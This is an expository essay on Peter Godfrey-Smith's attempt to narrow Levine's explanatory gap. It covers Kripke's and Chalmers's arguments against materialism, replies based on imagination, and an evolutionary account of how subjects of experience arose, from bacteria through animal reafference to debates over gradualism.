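# Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Evolving Across the Explanatory Gap" and the hard problem of consciousness

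## What is the explanatory gap, and what does Godfrey-Smith's paper try to do about it?

The explanatory gap is our failure to see why a given physical state should feel the way it does, even if the feeling and the state are the same thing. The philosopher Joseph Levine introduced the term in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). In his short paper *Evolving Across the Explanatory Gap* (2019), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith treats the gap as one way of expressing the most persistent part of the mind-body problem. He thinks we can narrow it by examining what it is to be a subject and how subjects evolved.

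When someone stubs a toe, nerve endings respond to the blow, signals travel to the spinal cord and brain, and the person swears and grabs the foot. A physiologist can study all of that from outside. But the person also feels pain. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Godfrey-Smith uses "subjective experience" as his broadest term for any state that feels like something to whoever or whatever is in it. Many philosophers call the same thing phenomenal consciousness, or speak of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. Godfrey-Smith is wary of the word "consciousness" here because it suggests something sophisticated. He wonders whether damage feels like anything to a squid, but he doesn't think this is the same as wondering whether squid are conscious. His candidates for the most basic subjective experiences include thirst and the feeling of not having enough air.

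### Kripke's argument

Materialism is the view that everything mental, including experience, is physical. One form of it, the identity theory of the 1950s and 1960s, equates mental states with brain states. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Materialism, Then and Now*, describes how the Australian philosopher David Armstrong reached this theory. On Armstrong's account, we identify a mental state by its causal role, especially as a cause of behaviour. Scientists then find out which neural state plays that role, and we conclude that the mental state is that neural state. The standard example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, though "C-fibres" is just a placeholder for whatever the right neural state turns out to be.

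Identity theorists regarded such identities as contingent, meaning true but not bound to be true. As Soames notes in *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), they put pain and C-fibres on a level with water and H2O, or lightning and electrical discharge, and took all of these identities to be contingent. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), argued that they were wrong about every one of them. His argument against the identity of pain with C-fibre firing has four steps:

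1. "Pain" and "C-fibre firing" are rigid designators. Each picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which it picks out anything.
2. If two rigid designators name one thing, the identity is necessary, since nothing can come apart from itself.
3. It seems that C-fibres could fire without any pain, and that there could be pain without C-fibres.
4. If these are real possibilities, the identity is not necessary, and so, by step 2, it does not hold at all.

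"The inventor of bifocals" is not a rigid term. It picks out Benjamin Franklin, but Franklin could have lived without inventing anything, so it is only contingently true that he is the inventor of bifocals. Kripke found it absurd to treat pain in this way, because a particular pain could not have existed without being a pain. An identity theorist therefore cannot admit that mind and body could exist without each other and still claim that they are contingently identical.

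The remaining option is to deny that one could exist without the other, and to explain why it seems possible. Kripke accepted that this sometimes works. It seems that heat might have turned out not to be molecular motion, but heat is necessarily molecular motion. He argued that we identify heat by the sensation it produces in us, so when we think we are imagining heat without molecular motion, we are really imagining something else that produces the same sensation. Something else could produce that sensation, but it would not be heat, so this possibility doesn't count against the claim that heat is molecular motion.

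The same treatment fails for pain. If we imagine a creature without C-fibres in a state that feels exactly like pain, we have imagined pain, because any state that feels like pain is pain. Kripke also made this point with a story about creation. To make heat, God only has to set molecules moving. But after making creatures with firing C-fibres, God would still seem to have to decide whether they feel the firing as pain, as a tickle, or as nothing.

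In the opening paragraph of his 2019 paper, Godfrey-Smith says Kripke concluded that physicalism, another name for materialism, is false. Kripke's own conclusion was more guarded. He defined materialism strictly, as the view that "a physical description of the world is a complete description of it", with any mental facts following necessarily from the physical ones. He claimed that his considerations "tell heavily against the usual forms of materialism", but conceded that the failure of the usual replies does not prove that no reply exists. A materialist could therefore still answer the argument by finding some other reason why step 3 seems true.

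### Levine's reply

Levine shared the intuition behind step 3 but rejected Kripke's conclusion. We can conceive of pain without C-fibres, but this is a fact about what we know and understand, and it does not settle what is really possible. A materialist can insist that pain is necessarily C-fibre firing, even if we can imagine otherwise. Levine thought materialists could make this reply, but it left him uneasy. It does not explain why this identity still seems contingent, when the identity of heat with molecular motion stops seeming contingent once we are clear about what we are imagining.

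Levine's reason was that the two identities differ in how much they explain. Before scientists knew what heat was, people knew it as whatever caused sensations of warmth, made the mercury in thermometers expand and made some gases rise. Levine thought this causal role is all there is to our notion of heat, so once physics and chemistry explain how moving molecules could play it, there is nothing more about heat to understand.

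The claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres also explains a good deal. A sharp piece of metal breaks the skin and excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, which set off avoidance. This accounts for what pain does, but our concept of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about C-fibre firing explains why it should feel that way rather than some other way. Levine made the same point about colour. Even with full physical accounts of seeing a ripe McIntosh apple and seeing a cucumber, it seems just as easy to imagine the cucumber process underlying the reddish experience as the apple process. Levine agreed that heat also has a feel that molecular motion does not explain, but he said this is the original problem again, since the feel of warmth belongs to the perceiver.

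By 1983 many materialists had moved from the identity theory to functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of what it does, not what it is made of. Functionalism allows brains and quite different systems to share a mental state, so the possibility of pain without C-fibres is no objection to it. Levine did not think this helped. He cited Ned Block's thought experiment in which the entire nation of China satisfies the functional description of pain. It seems possible that the nation would satisfy it without being in pain. We can also still ask why any state that does the job of pain should feel the way pain does.

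A harder objection is that explanation has to stop somewhere. Levine raised it himself, using the example of the gravitational constant. Physicists do not derive its value from any basic law, and this bothers almost nobody. Perhaps the link between C-fibres and pain is a brute fact of the same sort. Levine replied that experience occurs only in highly organised physical systems, and that it would be odd for primitive facts to appear at that level. This is a fair reply to a materialist, who presumably expects facts about complicated systems to make sense in terms of simpler ones. The reply is incomplete, as Levine admitted, because he had no theory of what it takes for one thing to make another intelligible, and without one nobody can say exactly what is missing.

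The gap also has a practical consequence. Suppose we meet aliens who behave as we do when hurt, but whose hydraulic nervous systems have "D-valves" that open where our C-fibres fire. Pain might be C-fibre firing alone, or it might be either C-fibre firing or D-valve opening. If we understood why C-fibre firing hurts, we could check whether the valves share the relevant property. As things stand, Levine argued, no evidence could decide between the two hypotheses, even if there is a fact about which is true.

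None of this shows that materialism is false. Levine returned to the distinction in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, where he separated two ways in which a theory can leave something out. It may have no terms that refer to the thing, as a theory of extended bodies has none for Descartes's unextended mind, or it may refer to the thing but fail to explain it. A materialist theory could therefore refer to everything that exists and still fail to explain some of it, which Levine considered a deep inadequacy. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, in his later work he increasingly questions whether physicalism can meet the demand for explanation, and he has moved from his 1983 position towards strong emergentism, roughly the view that experience arises from physical systems as something fundamentally new.

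### The hard problem

The explanatory gap is often called the hard problem of consciousness, a name that comes from David Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). Chalmers contrasted the hard problem with problems he called easy, though he expected them to take a century or two to solve, such as how a system discriminates stimuli, reports its own states, focuses attention, or differs when awake and asleep. Each of these is about how a system performs some function, so describing the mechanism that performs it is a full explanation. The hard problem is why performing these functions comes with experience at all. Someone who learns how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information and still asks why it is a gene has misunderstood what a gene is, but someone who learns how the brain discriminates and reports colours can still ask why there is any experience of them without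 making that kind of mistake.

The hard problem and the explanatory gap are closely related, and Chalmers borrowed Levine's term "explanatory gap" for what lies between the functions and the experience. But the hard problem is a question about the world, while the gap is a shortfall in our understanding. The gap shows up when we try to answer that question, or the narrower one of why pain feels the way it does and not some other way. The claim that materialism is false goes further than either, because it is about what exists. Levine did not go that far in 1983, but Chalmers later did, arguing that reductive methods must fail and proposing a theory that explains experience without reducing it to anything else.

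### The 2019 paper

Godfrey-Smith has been professor of history and philosophy of science at the University of Sydney since 2017, after posts at Stanford, Harvard and the City University of New York. Alongside his philosophical work, his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists several field studies of octopuses, the main subject of his book *Other Minds* (2016).

In the abstract of "Evolving Across the Explanatory Gap", Godfrey-Smith describes the paper as an attempt to "narrow and reshape" Levine's gap by using the concept of subjectivity in two ways. Subjectivity here means having a point of view, sensing things, and seeking some of them while avoiding others. He uses the concept to weaken the arguments against materialism, in part by asking what happens when we imagine a mind separated from a body. He also presents subjectivity as "an explicable evolutionary product" and discusses a series of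 events in the history of life that bear on the origin of subjective experience.

He had been working towards this combination since at least 2016, when he approached the gap in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* by asking how living activity rests on physical processes, how cognition rests on living activity, and how experience might rest on both. In 2017 he gave the Jack Smart Lecture at the Australian National University, titled "Materialism, Subjectivity, and Evolution". The 2019 paper centres on the subject of experience. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021), he examined whether experience can have been partly present and partly absent, a question that any evolutionary account has to address.

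To close the gap, someone would have to explain pain as physicists explained heat, by describing the neural process in a way that shows why it hurts. Denying the gap means holding that how pain feels leaves nothing more to explain. Levine thought materialists could escape his argument only by denying or dissolving the intuition behind it, and he expected this to require a more "eliminationist" line on qualia than many of them would accept. Godfrey-Smith accepts that some states feel like something and that their physical basis needs explaining, but he does not promise a solution. In the 2016 paper he said he aimed "to narrow the gap and change the framing of the discussion", not to put the issue entirely to rest. He expected the problem to look different once we understood the steps from matter to life and from life to cognition, and no longer simply asked how consciousness can exist in a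 physical system.

The gap can be narrowed by degrees, then, and there are two ways to do it. One is to show that the gap is smaller than it looks. Levine held that we can imagine C-fibres firing without pain because nothing we know about the firing explains the pain. If this is easy to imagine for some other reason, such as the way human imagination works, then the ease is no longer good evidence that an explanation is missing. That wouldn't show that we have the explanation, and Levine's question about the aliens with D-valves would be as hard as before.

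The other way is to explain more, and Godfrey-Smith turns to evolution to do this. Feinberg and Mallatt took a similar approach the same year in *Subjectivity "Demystified"* (2019). They set out to deduce the living and neural features behind basic consciousness, and identified vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods as the animals that have them. Chalmers had already complained that writers on consciousness often begin with the mystery of experience and end with a theory of something more tractable, such as reportability, so that the reader feels like "the victim of a bait-and-switch". An evolutionary history of subjects is open to the same objection unless being a subject, in the sense that the history explains, has something to do with how it feels to be one.

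## Does our ability to imagine mind and body apart count against materialism?

Kripke left materialists one way out, which was to accept that pain and C-fibre firing seem separable but explain why without granting that they really could be separate. Godfrey-Smith looks for the explanation in how people imagine minds and bodies. In the abstract of the 2019 paper, he describes the notion of a "point of view" as helpful in "defusing arguments against materialism". In *Materialism, Then and Now*, he refers readers to that paper for his replies to the knowledge argument and the zombie argument.

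The philosopher Frank Jackson's knowledge argument is about Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact, including those about colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she already knew all the physical facts, she seems to have learned a non-physical one. The zombie argument starts from a creature that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experience. If such a creature is possible, all the physical facts could hold without experience, so experience must be something beyond them.

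Nobody can occupy a point of view just by reading a description of it. A materialist can use this against the knowledge argument. Mary's textbooks describe the state people are in when they see red, but reading them does not put her in that state. So even if the state is wholly physical, we should expect it to be new to her when she first sees red.

### Two ways of imagining

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith gives a fuller reply to arguments that start from what we can conceive. He borrows Thomas Nagel's distinction between perceptual imagining, which is imagining seeing something, and sympathetic imagining, which is imagining being it.

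Suppose that pain is the firing of C-fibres. Someone who pictures the fibres, perhaps as they would look under a microscope, imagines them perceptually. Someone who imagines having a burnt hand imagines the pain sympathetically. Both are imagining the same kind of event, but nothing in either act reveals this, and we can perform one without the other. We can picture the fibres without the pain, which gives us something like a zombie, or imagine the pain without the fibres. So if materialism were true, Godfrey-Smith argues, "it would still seem false, because of the way our imaginations work".

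Kripke had challenged materialists to explain why heat is different from pain, and the distinction also suggests an answer. We can picture both a hot iron bar and its molecules from outside, as if by zooming in. However far we zoom in on a nerve, we still only picture it from outside and don't arrive at a feeling.

Godfrey-Smith does not deny that we can imagine mind and body apart. Eric Marcus made the bolder claim in 2004 that zombies are not conceivable at all. Woodling's *Imagining Zombies* (2014) objected that Marcus relied on an overly restrictive principle of imagination. Godfrey-Smith avoids that dispute because his reply to the argument against materialism works even if zombies are easy to imagine.

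In a footnote, Godfrey-Smith puts the point in Bayesian terms, using the rules for how evidence should change the probability we give a claim. If the intuition of separability is equally likely whether materialism is true or false, it should not change the probability we give materialism. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.6 for materialism, and the chance of having the intuition is 0.9 either way. The chance that materialism is true and the intuition occurs is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the chance that materialism is false and the intuition occurs is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Given the intuition, the probability of materialism is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6, as before. A sceptic who started at 0.2 would stay at 0.2, so this reasoning does not support materialism.

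The result depends on the intuition being roughly as likely under materialism as otherwise. If its chance of occurring were only 0.3 under materialism and still 0.9 otherwise, the probability of materialism would fall from 0.6 to about 0.33. If the chances were 0.9 and 1, it would fall only to about 0.57. Nagel's distinction gives us a fairly good reason to put the chance under materialism high, since readers can check for themselves that they can imagine a feeling without picturing any nerves.

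The reply is less effective if conceiving doesn't require imagining. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) calls a situation positively conceivable if we can clearly and distinctly imagine it, and negatively conceivable if we cannot rule it out by reasoning alone. Nagel's distinction bears mainly on the positive notion. A person who formed no mental images could still try to deduce from the complete physical truth about the world that someone is in pain, and fail. That failure is close to what Levine meant by the explanatory gap, so Godfrey-Smith's reply weakens Kripke's conclusion more than Levine's.

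### Leibniz's mill

In the 2016 paper, Godfrey-Smith also applies a biological argument to a thought experiment in Leibniz's *Monadology* (1714). Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that we should look for perception in simple substances and not in anything made of parts.

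The parts of a mill behave as large objects do, but the chemistry that keeps a cell alive happens in water at the scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, where matter behaves differently. Molecules move without any outside source of power, and water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, in what the biophysicist Peter Hoffmann calls a "molecular storm". Electrical charge also affects everything at this scale. The parts of a cell that make proteins are subject to forces much stronger than any they can exert, so they cannot drive a process as a water wheel drives a millstone. Instead, they nudge random movements so that a vast number of mostly meaningless changes produces a consistent result.

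Hoffmann is willing to call such things machines, but the chemist Peter Moore isn't, because he thinks a machine has tightly coupled parts that interact predictably. As far as Godfrey-Smith can see, they agree about what happens inside cells and disagree only about the word "machine".

Godfrey-Smith says the reply from imagination is enough to reject the conceivability arguments without this biology. The biology adds a separate reason to distrust them. Someone who feels sure that brain processes could never amount to pain is relying on a sense of what those processes can do. If that sense comes from experience with gears and levers, it is a poor guide to what cells can do, whether or not Nagel's distinction helps.

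But this is the weaker of the two arguments. A zombie duplicates every molecule of its conscious twin, including the molecular storm, and Chalmers frames the problem around the complete microphysical truth about the universe, whatever that turns out to be. A biophysicist who knows the storm well and still finds zombies conceivable is not making the mistake Godfrey-Smith describes. Similarly, Leibniz could walk through a nanoscale mill, find charge and random motion as well as parts pushing one another, and still ask where the perception is.

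Godfrey-Smith concedes that we would still have to work at a different level of description to explain how all this activity amounts to human perception. He also suspects that an observer inside a cell would be drawn to panpsychism, the view that mind is present in all matter, and he thinks that would be a mistake too. So his point is only that intuitions in either direction are unreliable here.

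### From qualities to subjects

Levine built his case on qualities such as the reddish look of a ripe apple. In his book *Metazoa* (2020), Godfrey-Smith objects to treating experiences of this kind, such as staring at a Rothko painting and letting the colour wash over you, as the standard examples. He prefers to start from experiences that involve "a scene, plus the feeling of being part of it". The puzzle is then how a material world came to contain subjects with a point of view on it.

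This change gives scientists more structure to explain, because a patch of red considered by itself has little. A subject in a scene senses things from a particular place, changes what it senses by moving, and seeks some of the things it meets while avoiding others. Biologists can investigate all of this. The change also connects the two halves of Godfrey-Smith's project, because imagining sympathetically involves imagining having a subject's point of view.

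Still, someone could accept everything Godfrey-Smith says about subjects and deny that the gap has shrunk. The Guide to Reality blog post *Different Approaches to Subjectivity* (2020) favours panqualityism over standard materialism. Panqualityism is roughly the view that qualities such as redness are basic features of nature, which physics leaves out because it describes only structure. On this view subjectivity is a separate and relatively tractable problem. The philosopher Sam Coleman, who defends panqualityism, tackles it with higher-order thought theory, which holds that a further thought about a mental state makes that state conscious. The post welcomes the evolutionary approach in Godfrey-Smith's 2019 paper as another option.

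A panqualityist can therefore accept the whole evolutionary account of subjects and still treat redness as a basic, unexplained ingredient. To resist this, Godfrey-Smith has to show that explaining what it is to be a subject leaves no separate problem about qualities, which he can't do just by choosing different examples of experience.

### Chalmers's and Levine's objections

If the reply from imagination succeeds, it removes a reason for rejecting materialism, but it does not explain experience. Chalmers and Levine have argued that replies of this kind achieve less than materialists hope.

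Chalmers discusses what Daniel Stoljar named the phenomenal concept strategy. Materialists who use it accept the explanatory gap but attribute it to the special nature of our concepts of experience. In one version, Christopher Hill develops a suggestion of Nagel's and argues that we use quite distinct faculties to think about experiences and about physical processes. Godfrey-Smith's reply closely resembles this strategy, but it concerns imagination instead of concepts.

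On Chalmers's analysis, a materialist who takes this route must identify some feature of human psychology that explains why we face the gap. The feature must also be one that we can explain in physical terms, or it will leave a gap of its own. Chalmers argues that no feature can meet both conditions, and his test is to ask whether a zombie would have it:

- If we can conceive of a zombie that lacks the feature, the physical facts do not explain the feature, and we have a second gap like the first.
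- If we cannot, the feature does not explain our situation with regard to consciousness, because zombies would have the feature without being in our situation.

Chalmers supports the claim about zombies by imagining Mary's zombie twin leaving the black-and-white room. Zombie Mary would gain the ability to sort red things together, and might learn that she is "in this state now". But he thinks she would not learn what seeing red is like, since for her there is nothing to learn. He also imagines two zombies arguing over whether they are conscious, and finds it plausible that the one who denies being conscious is right.

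We can also ask whether a zombie could imagine sympathetically. If imagining pain requires feeling it faintly, a zombie could not do it, and we would have to explain that faint feeling as well. If it requires only certain brain processes, a zombie could do it too, and sympathetic imagining would not explain how we know what pain is like.

Levine reached a similar verdict in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Materialist Constraint* (2007). The constraint is that a materialist account may appeal only to properties and relations that can be physically realised. Levine examined several versions of the strategy, including John Perry's, and argued that none of them meets this constraint. He concluded that we have to bring in some relation such as acquaintance, a person's direct contact with their own experience. According to Closer To Truth's summary, he objects that these strategies tend only to relocate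 the problem, because acquaintance itself resists physical explanation.

These objections would be serious if Godfrey-Smith claimed to have explained the gap away, but he can answer that he only has to explain why mind and body are so easy to imagine apart. A zombie would find this easy too. Since it is physically identical to its conscious twin, it would also insist that mind and body seem separable, and brain processes would be enough to make it do so. Chalmers can reply that a conscious person has better grounds for saying this than a zombie has, because the person is acquainted with real experience. But he would then be arguing from acquaintance rather than from what we can imagine.

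For many years, Levine agreed with Godfrey-Smith that our ability to imagine mind and body apart doesn't show that they can exist apart. According to Closer To Truth, he later adopted an emergentist view on which a zombie world is possible, and only the laws connecting physical states with experience prevent ours from being one. Godfrey-Smith's argument about imagination does not lessen the doubts about physical explanation that accompanied this change.

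### The positive case for materialism

If the intuition doesn't change the probability of materialism, we need some other justification for the initial probability. Armstrong and his fellow materialist J. J. C. Smart relied partly on simplicity. Godfrey-Smith rejects this argument. He thinks simple theories are useful starting points in science because new data can lead us from them to better ones, but that simplicity is no reason to believe a theory about mind and body.

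He argues instead from the continuity of living things. Dualism, the view that mind is non-physical, is most plausible if humans are very different from everything else. But sensing, valuing events and tracking self and other all have simple beginnings, some of them in single-celled organisms. A dualist who thinks that mind and body interact might have to say that "little scraps" of non-physical stuff were added at many stages. Otherwise, full-fledged experience would have to arrive at a single stage, which Godfrey-Smith thinks is increasingly implausible as researchers find apparent signs of experience in crabs, bees and octopuses.

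This is a good argument against Descartes's kind of dualism, but panpsychists have no difficulty with continuity. Godfrey-Smith replies that the standard arguments against materialism and dualism push people to panpsychism, which loses much of its appeal once we have answered the arguments against materialism. He has a good answer to the ones that rely on imagination, but a panpsychist can start instead from Levine's question of why a physical process should feel the way it does. Godfrey-Smith needs the evolutionary half of his project to answer that question. In the programme of his 2022 Jean-Nicod lectures, he described his evolutionary account as having "some features of a 'how possibly' explanation", though he also intended it to be empirically motivated.

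## Can evolution explain how subjects of experience arose?

Godfrey-Smith answers Levine's question with a history of how living things became subjects and how some of those subjects came to feel things. Closer To Truth's *Godfrey-Smith's Naturalist Gradualist Diversified Evolution of Consciousness* describes the 2019 version as a narrative covering early nervous systems, motor control and animals' monitoring of their own actions. His 2016 paper starts further back and gives rough dates. He covered the animal part again in a 2017 talk, *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, and revised some of the story in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*. Biologists disagree a good deal about the dates, but less about the order in which the main groups of animals branched off.

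### From bacteria to the Cambrian

The history begins with single cells. Bacteria and archaea, another group of simple cells, split about 3.5 billion years ago, and members of both sense events and respond in ways that help keep them alive. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals and away from others by comparing what it senses now with what it sensed a few seconds earlier. It swims straight on if conditions are improving and tumbles in a random new direction if they are getting worse.

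Unlike a digital camera, which also senses and computes, *E. coli* maintains a metabolism and controls its own boundary. Some conditions are therefore better for it than others, and it seeks the better ones. Godfrey-Smith calls this kind of activity proto-cognition and thinks it gives a cell a minimal kind of subjectivity. He leaves open whether a cell could live without proto-cognition, though even *Mycoplasma*, parasitic bacteria that are among the simplest organisms known, adjust their metabolism to outside events.

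Animals evolved perhaps 800 to 900 million years ago. Their bodies were a new kind of subject, with cells that could specialise in tasks that a single cell has to combine. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, point out that one membrane separates a cell from its surroundings, whereas a many-celled animal has to establish itself as a self by coordinating its parts. Sponges manage some simple behaviour without a nervous system.

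Nervous systems probably followed about 700 million years ago. A neuron has long projections, so it can affect a distant cell quickly without affecting all the cells in between. Godfrey-Smith suspects that the first nervous systems mostly coordinated the body itself, whereas philosophers often picture the nervous system as a computer added to a living body to connect its senses to its behaviour. Fossils from the Ediacaran period, 635 to 540 million years ago, show soft-bodied animals with no legs, claws or antennae and no sign of complicated eyes. Many seem to have stayed on the sea floor, grazing on microbes or filtering food from the water, and there is little or no evidence that they hunted one another. Nervous systems at this stage gave large bodies the ability to act as a unit.

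From about 540 million years ago, in the Cambrian period, animals had legs, claws and eyes that formed images, and some of them hunted others. New bodies made new behaviour possible, which in turn favoured further changes in bodies. Nervous systems began to link perception and action in a fine-grained way, which we now think of as their main job. An animal could now track objects at a distance, and it had to act on them before they got away or attacked.

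Species with complex behaviour eventually evolved in three groups: arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods. Their last common ancestor was probably a simple worm-like creature of the Ediacaran, so most of the abilities of octopuses and humans evolved separately. In the 2017 talk, Godfrey-Smith calls octopuses the best case for the view that experience originated more than once.

### How an animal tells itself from the world

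An active animal's movements constantly change what it senses. Jékely and colleagues call any effect of an organism's own actions on its senses reafference, and any effect of external conditions or events exafference. The same eye registers both, so an animal that relies on its eyes needs some way to tell them apart.

If an animal turns its head 10 degrees to the right and nothing else moves, the whole image shifts 10 degrees to the left. The animal's nervous system can predict that shift from its own command to turn the head, and then subtract the prediction from the shift it senses.

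| Event | Sensed shift | Predicted shift | Remainder | How the animal treats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It turns and sees a rock | 10° | 10° | 0° | The rock is still |
| It turns and sees a fish | 13° | 10° | 3° | The fish has moved |
| A current swings it round | 10° | 0° | 10° | Something outside caused the shift |

The rock and the current both produce a shift of 10 degrees, so an animal with only the image could not tell its own turn from a push. With the prediction, it can attribute the expected part of the shift to its own action and treat the remainder as information about the world. This distinguishes self from other without requiring the animal to think about itself. The method can fail. If a tired muscle turns the head only 8 degrees, the rock's image shifts by 8 when the animal predicted 10, and the remainder of −2 makes a motionless rock seem to move.

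The biologists von Holst and Mittelstaedt introduced the idea of reafference, which is sensory input caused by an animal's own actions. They proposed that animals subtract the reafference they predict from what they sense, and pass on what is left, the "residual", to higher control centres. The signal carrying the prediction is now usually called a corollary discharge. Jékely and colleagues argue that this signal evolved later, and that reafference was useful before any animal could subtract it. For example, a jellyfish has gravity sensors around the edge of its bell that let it right itself when either its own swimming or a wave tilts it, and it doesn't need to distinguish between the two. Jékely and colleagues say that an animal has a "body-self" if it acts and senses as a single unit through loops of this kind. They mean a much more basic self than the conscious human one.

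*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* goes further and links the corollary discharge to feeling. It proposes that an animal can only feel what it senses if it has at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and a third neuron between them, so that a copy of the motor command can act on the sensory signal. This proposal is unusually definite, but it implies that animals with very simple nervous systems could have feelings. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and some of them compensate for reafference.

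### Degrees of experience without a scale

Godfrey-Smith is a gradualist about the evolution of experience: he thinks it came into being by degrees. His 2021 paper quotes Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, who doubt that this makes sense. They compare having a subjective point of view to membership of the United Nations, which a country either has or lacks. He replies that points of view can be more or less definite, and that our language may mislead us here. Biologists once might have insisted that everything is either alive or not. They now describe viruses as having some features of life and lacking others, and not much depends on whether we call a virus alive.

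Gradualism does not imply that we could rank animals from least to most conscious. Organisms can be more or less complex in their anatomy, genetics or life cycle, but there is no single ranking of their overall complexity. In the 2017 talk, Godfrey-Smith similarly separates sensing from evaluating. Bees have good eyes and are also good at instrumental learning, which is learning from the good and bad consequences of one's own actions. Spiders have complex behaviour, but researchers have not clearly shown that they learn in this way. Gastropods, such as snails and slugs, have much simpler eyes but do some instrumental learning. Godfrey-Smith warns that it is hard to show that an animal lacks an ability. If the pattern holds, though, a spider may have a fuller picture of events and a snail a stronger sense of whether they are good or bad, so neither would be ahead of the other on a single scale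 of consciousness.

The alternative to gradualism is a sharp threshold for consciousness. In *The hatching of consciousness*, a review of *Metazoa* and of a book by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, Birch (2021) imagines parents that aren't conscious having offspring that are. He agrees that such a threshold would be inexplicable if materialism is true. But he can't make sense of an animal that neither definitely feels nor definitely doesn't, and he counts this against materialism. If there were such animals, there would also be no definite answer to whether we owe them anything, such as not dropping them into boiling water.

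We can easily accept that a virus is a borderline case of life, because once we have listed what it can and can't do, there seems to be nothing more to find out. Levine and the materialists disagree about whether the same is true of a nematode's experience, so the analogy with life helps only those who already think it is.

Gradualism can also seem to imply that too many organisms have experience. If the felt side of the mind is just what cognition is like from the inside, and bacteria have a minimal form of cognition, then they might have a minimal form of experience. Biopsychism, a term the biologist Ernst Haeckel introduced in 1892, is the view that all living things have some experience. Godfrey-Smith does not dismiss it entirely, and he finds it more plausible than panpsychism because a living cell is a better candidate for a subject than a rock. But he prefers to say that a cell is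 a subject only in a minimal sense, and that experience requires a richer kind of sensing and action.

Godfrey-Smith doesn't prove this, but he shows that we can accept that our minds originated in abilities like those of *E. coli* without accepting that *E. coli* feels anything. In the 2017 talk, he says it probably feels like something to be an octopus, a bee or a crab, but he is more cautious about other invertebrates.

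### Latecomer or transformation?

Many scientists would place the origin of experience much later, because people do a great deal without any accompanying experience. David Milner and Melvyn Goodale distinguish two streams of visual processing in the mammalian brain. The ventral stream recognises objects and leads to visual experience. The dorsal stream guides reaching and basic navigation, and can do so even when a person denies seeing anything. If a person can reach for an object without a visual experience of it, perhaps a crab can do everything it does without any experience.

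The crab might lack a global workspace, a concept from the theory that Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene developed. Lakhany (2025), in *Evolution & Experience*, describes the workspace as a store that collects information from specialised parts of the brain and makes it available for high-level decisions. He compares a conscious state to a presidential briefing. Such a workspace is complex and probably rare among animals, so if experience depends on it, experience is what Godfrey-Smith calls a latecomer.

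Godfrey-Smith prefers what he calls the transformation view, in which late-evolving abilities changed experience but did not create it. These abilities may have pushed some experience so far into the background that we can hardly report or remember it. He points to sudden pain, thirst and shortage of air, which interrupt more organised thought and don't seem to need an internal model of the world.

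He also finds a fallacy in the inference from people to crabs. In the experiments, a person does one thing unconsciously while conscious of something else. It does not follow that anyone could do all of these things unconsciously at once. Similarly, the fact that any one nurse on a ward can take a break while the others work does not mean they can all take one at the same time.

This is a real fallacy, so the latecomer view does not follow from these experiments. But pain is no better evidence for the transformation view. When pain interrupts someone's thoughts, that person still has a human brain with whatever workspace it contains, so the case doesn't show that an animal without such a workspace could feel pain.

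The dispute also depends on how much we experience at once. In the 2021 paper, Godfrey-Smith discusses David Armstrong's example of a driver who suddenly realises that he has driven a long way without noticing. Godfrey-Smith thinks the road, the seat, hunger and mood all contributed to how it felt to be the driver, even if none of them had his attention, whereas some theorists would say the road was outside the driver's experience. Godfrey-Smith suggests that this broad kind of experience evolved before focused attention. He admits that we might instead attend to things one at a time, switching too quickly to notice, and that the breadth might have evolved later.

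Processing that stays in the background in humans may register in the experience of other animals, but Birch isn't sure what evidence could support this. LeDoux would assume, until someone shows otherwise, that animals do unconsciously whatever humans do unconsciously. That assumption is convenient for research, but it is hard to see why it should be the default for an animal that has only the processes in question.

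### Three objections and their replies

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that the 2016 paper fails to make sense of any of the three links in its history: from physical processes to life, from life to proto-cognition, and from metabolically based cognition to experience. He blames this largely on the nature of metabolism and its division into modules. Modules could be a problem for Godfrey-Smith if they meant that the chemistry that keeps a cell running had little to do with how the cell senses and responds. The chemistry would then be like a computer's power supply, which keeps the computer running but doesn't explain its calculations.

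Godfrey-Smith published a "Reply to Rosenberg" in the same journal that year. He also addresses the worry about separation in the 2016 paper, where he allows that metabolism and proto-cognition might be separable in principle but says they are closely connected in organisms like us. Nitric oxide, for example, affects how connections between neurons change, and it passes between neurons, blood vessels and the brain's supporting cells. This shows that the power supply is a poor comparison for a brain. It gives less support to the third link, because a process can be both metabolic and cognitive without being felt.

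De Weerd criticises bottom-up approaches, which start with simple animals and ask how experience evolved. De Weerd argues that a top-down approach, which starts with human consciousness and looks for similar mechanisms elsewhere, is compatible with a gradualist and evolutionary treatment. The criticism is aimed at both Veit and Godfrey-Smith. In *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit (2025) defends his own bottom-up account, replying that he welcomes any move away from human-centred research and that there are many positions between the two extremes. Godfrey-Smith already holds one of these intermediate positions, since the 2021 paper begins with the human driver and then asks how animals could have come to have experience of that kind.

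Lakhany objects that the transformation view gives experience no function. He assumes that experience is an adaptation, like wings or opposable thumbs, and that it helped animals by widening their range of behaviour. The workspace has an obvious use of this kind, because it lets an animal combine specialised abilities to meet situations that none of them could handle alone. He argues that Godfrey-Smith identifies no comparable benefit of experience.

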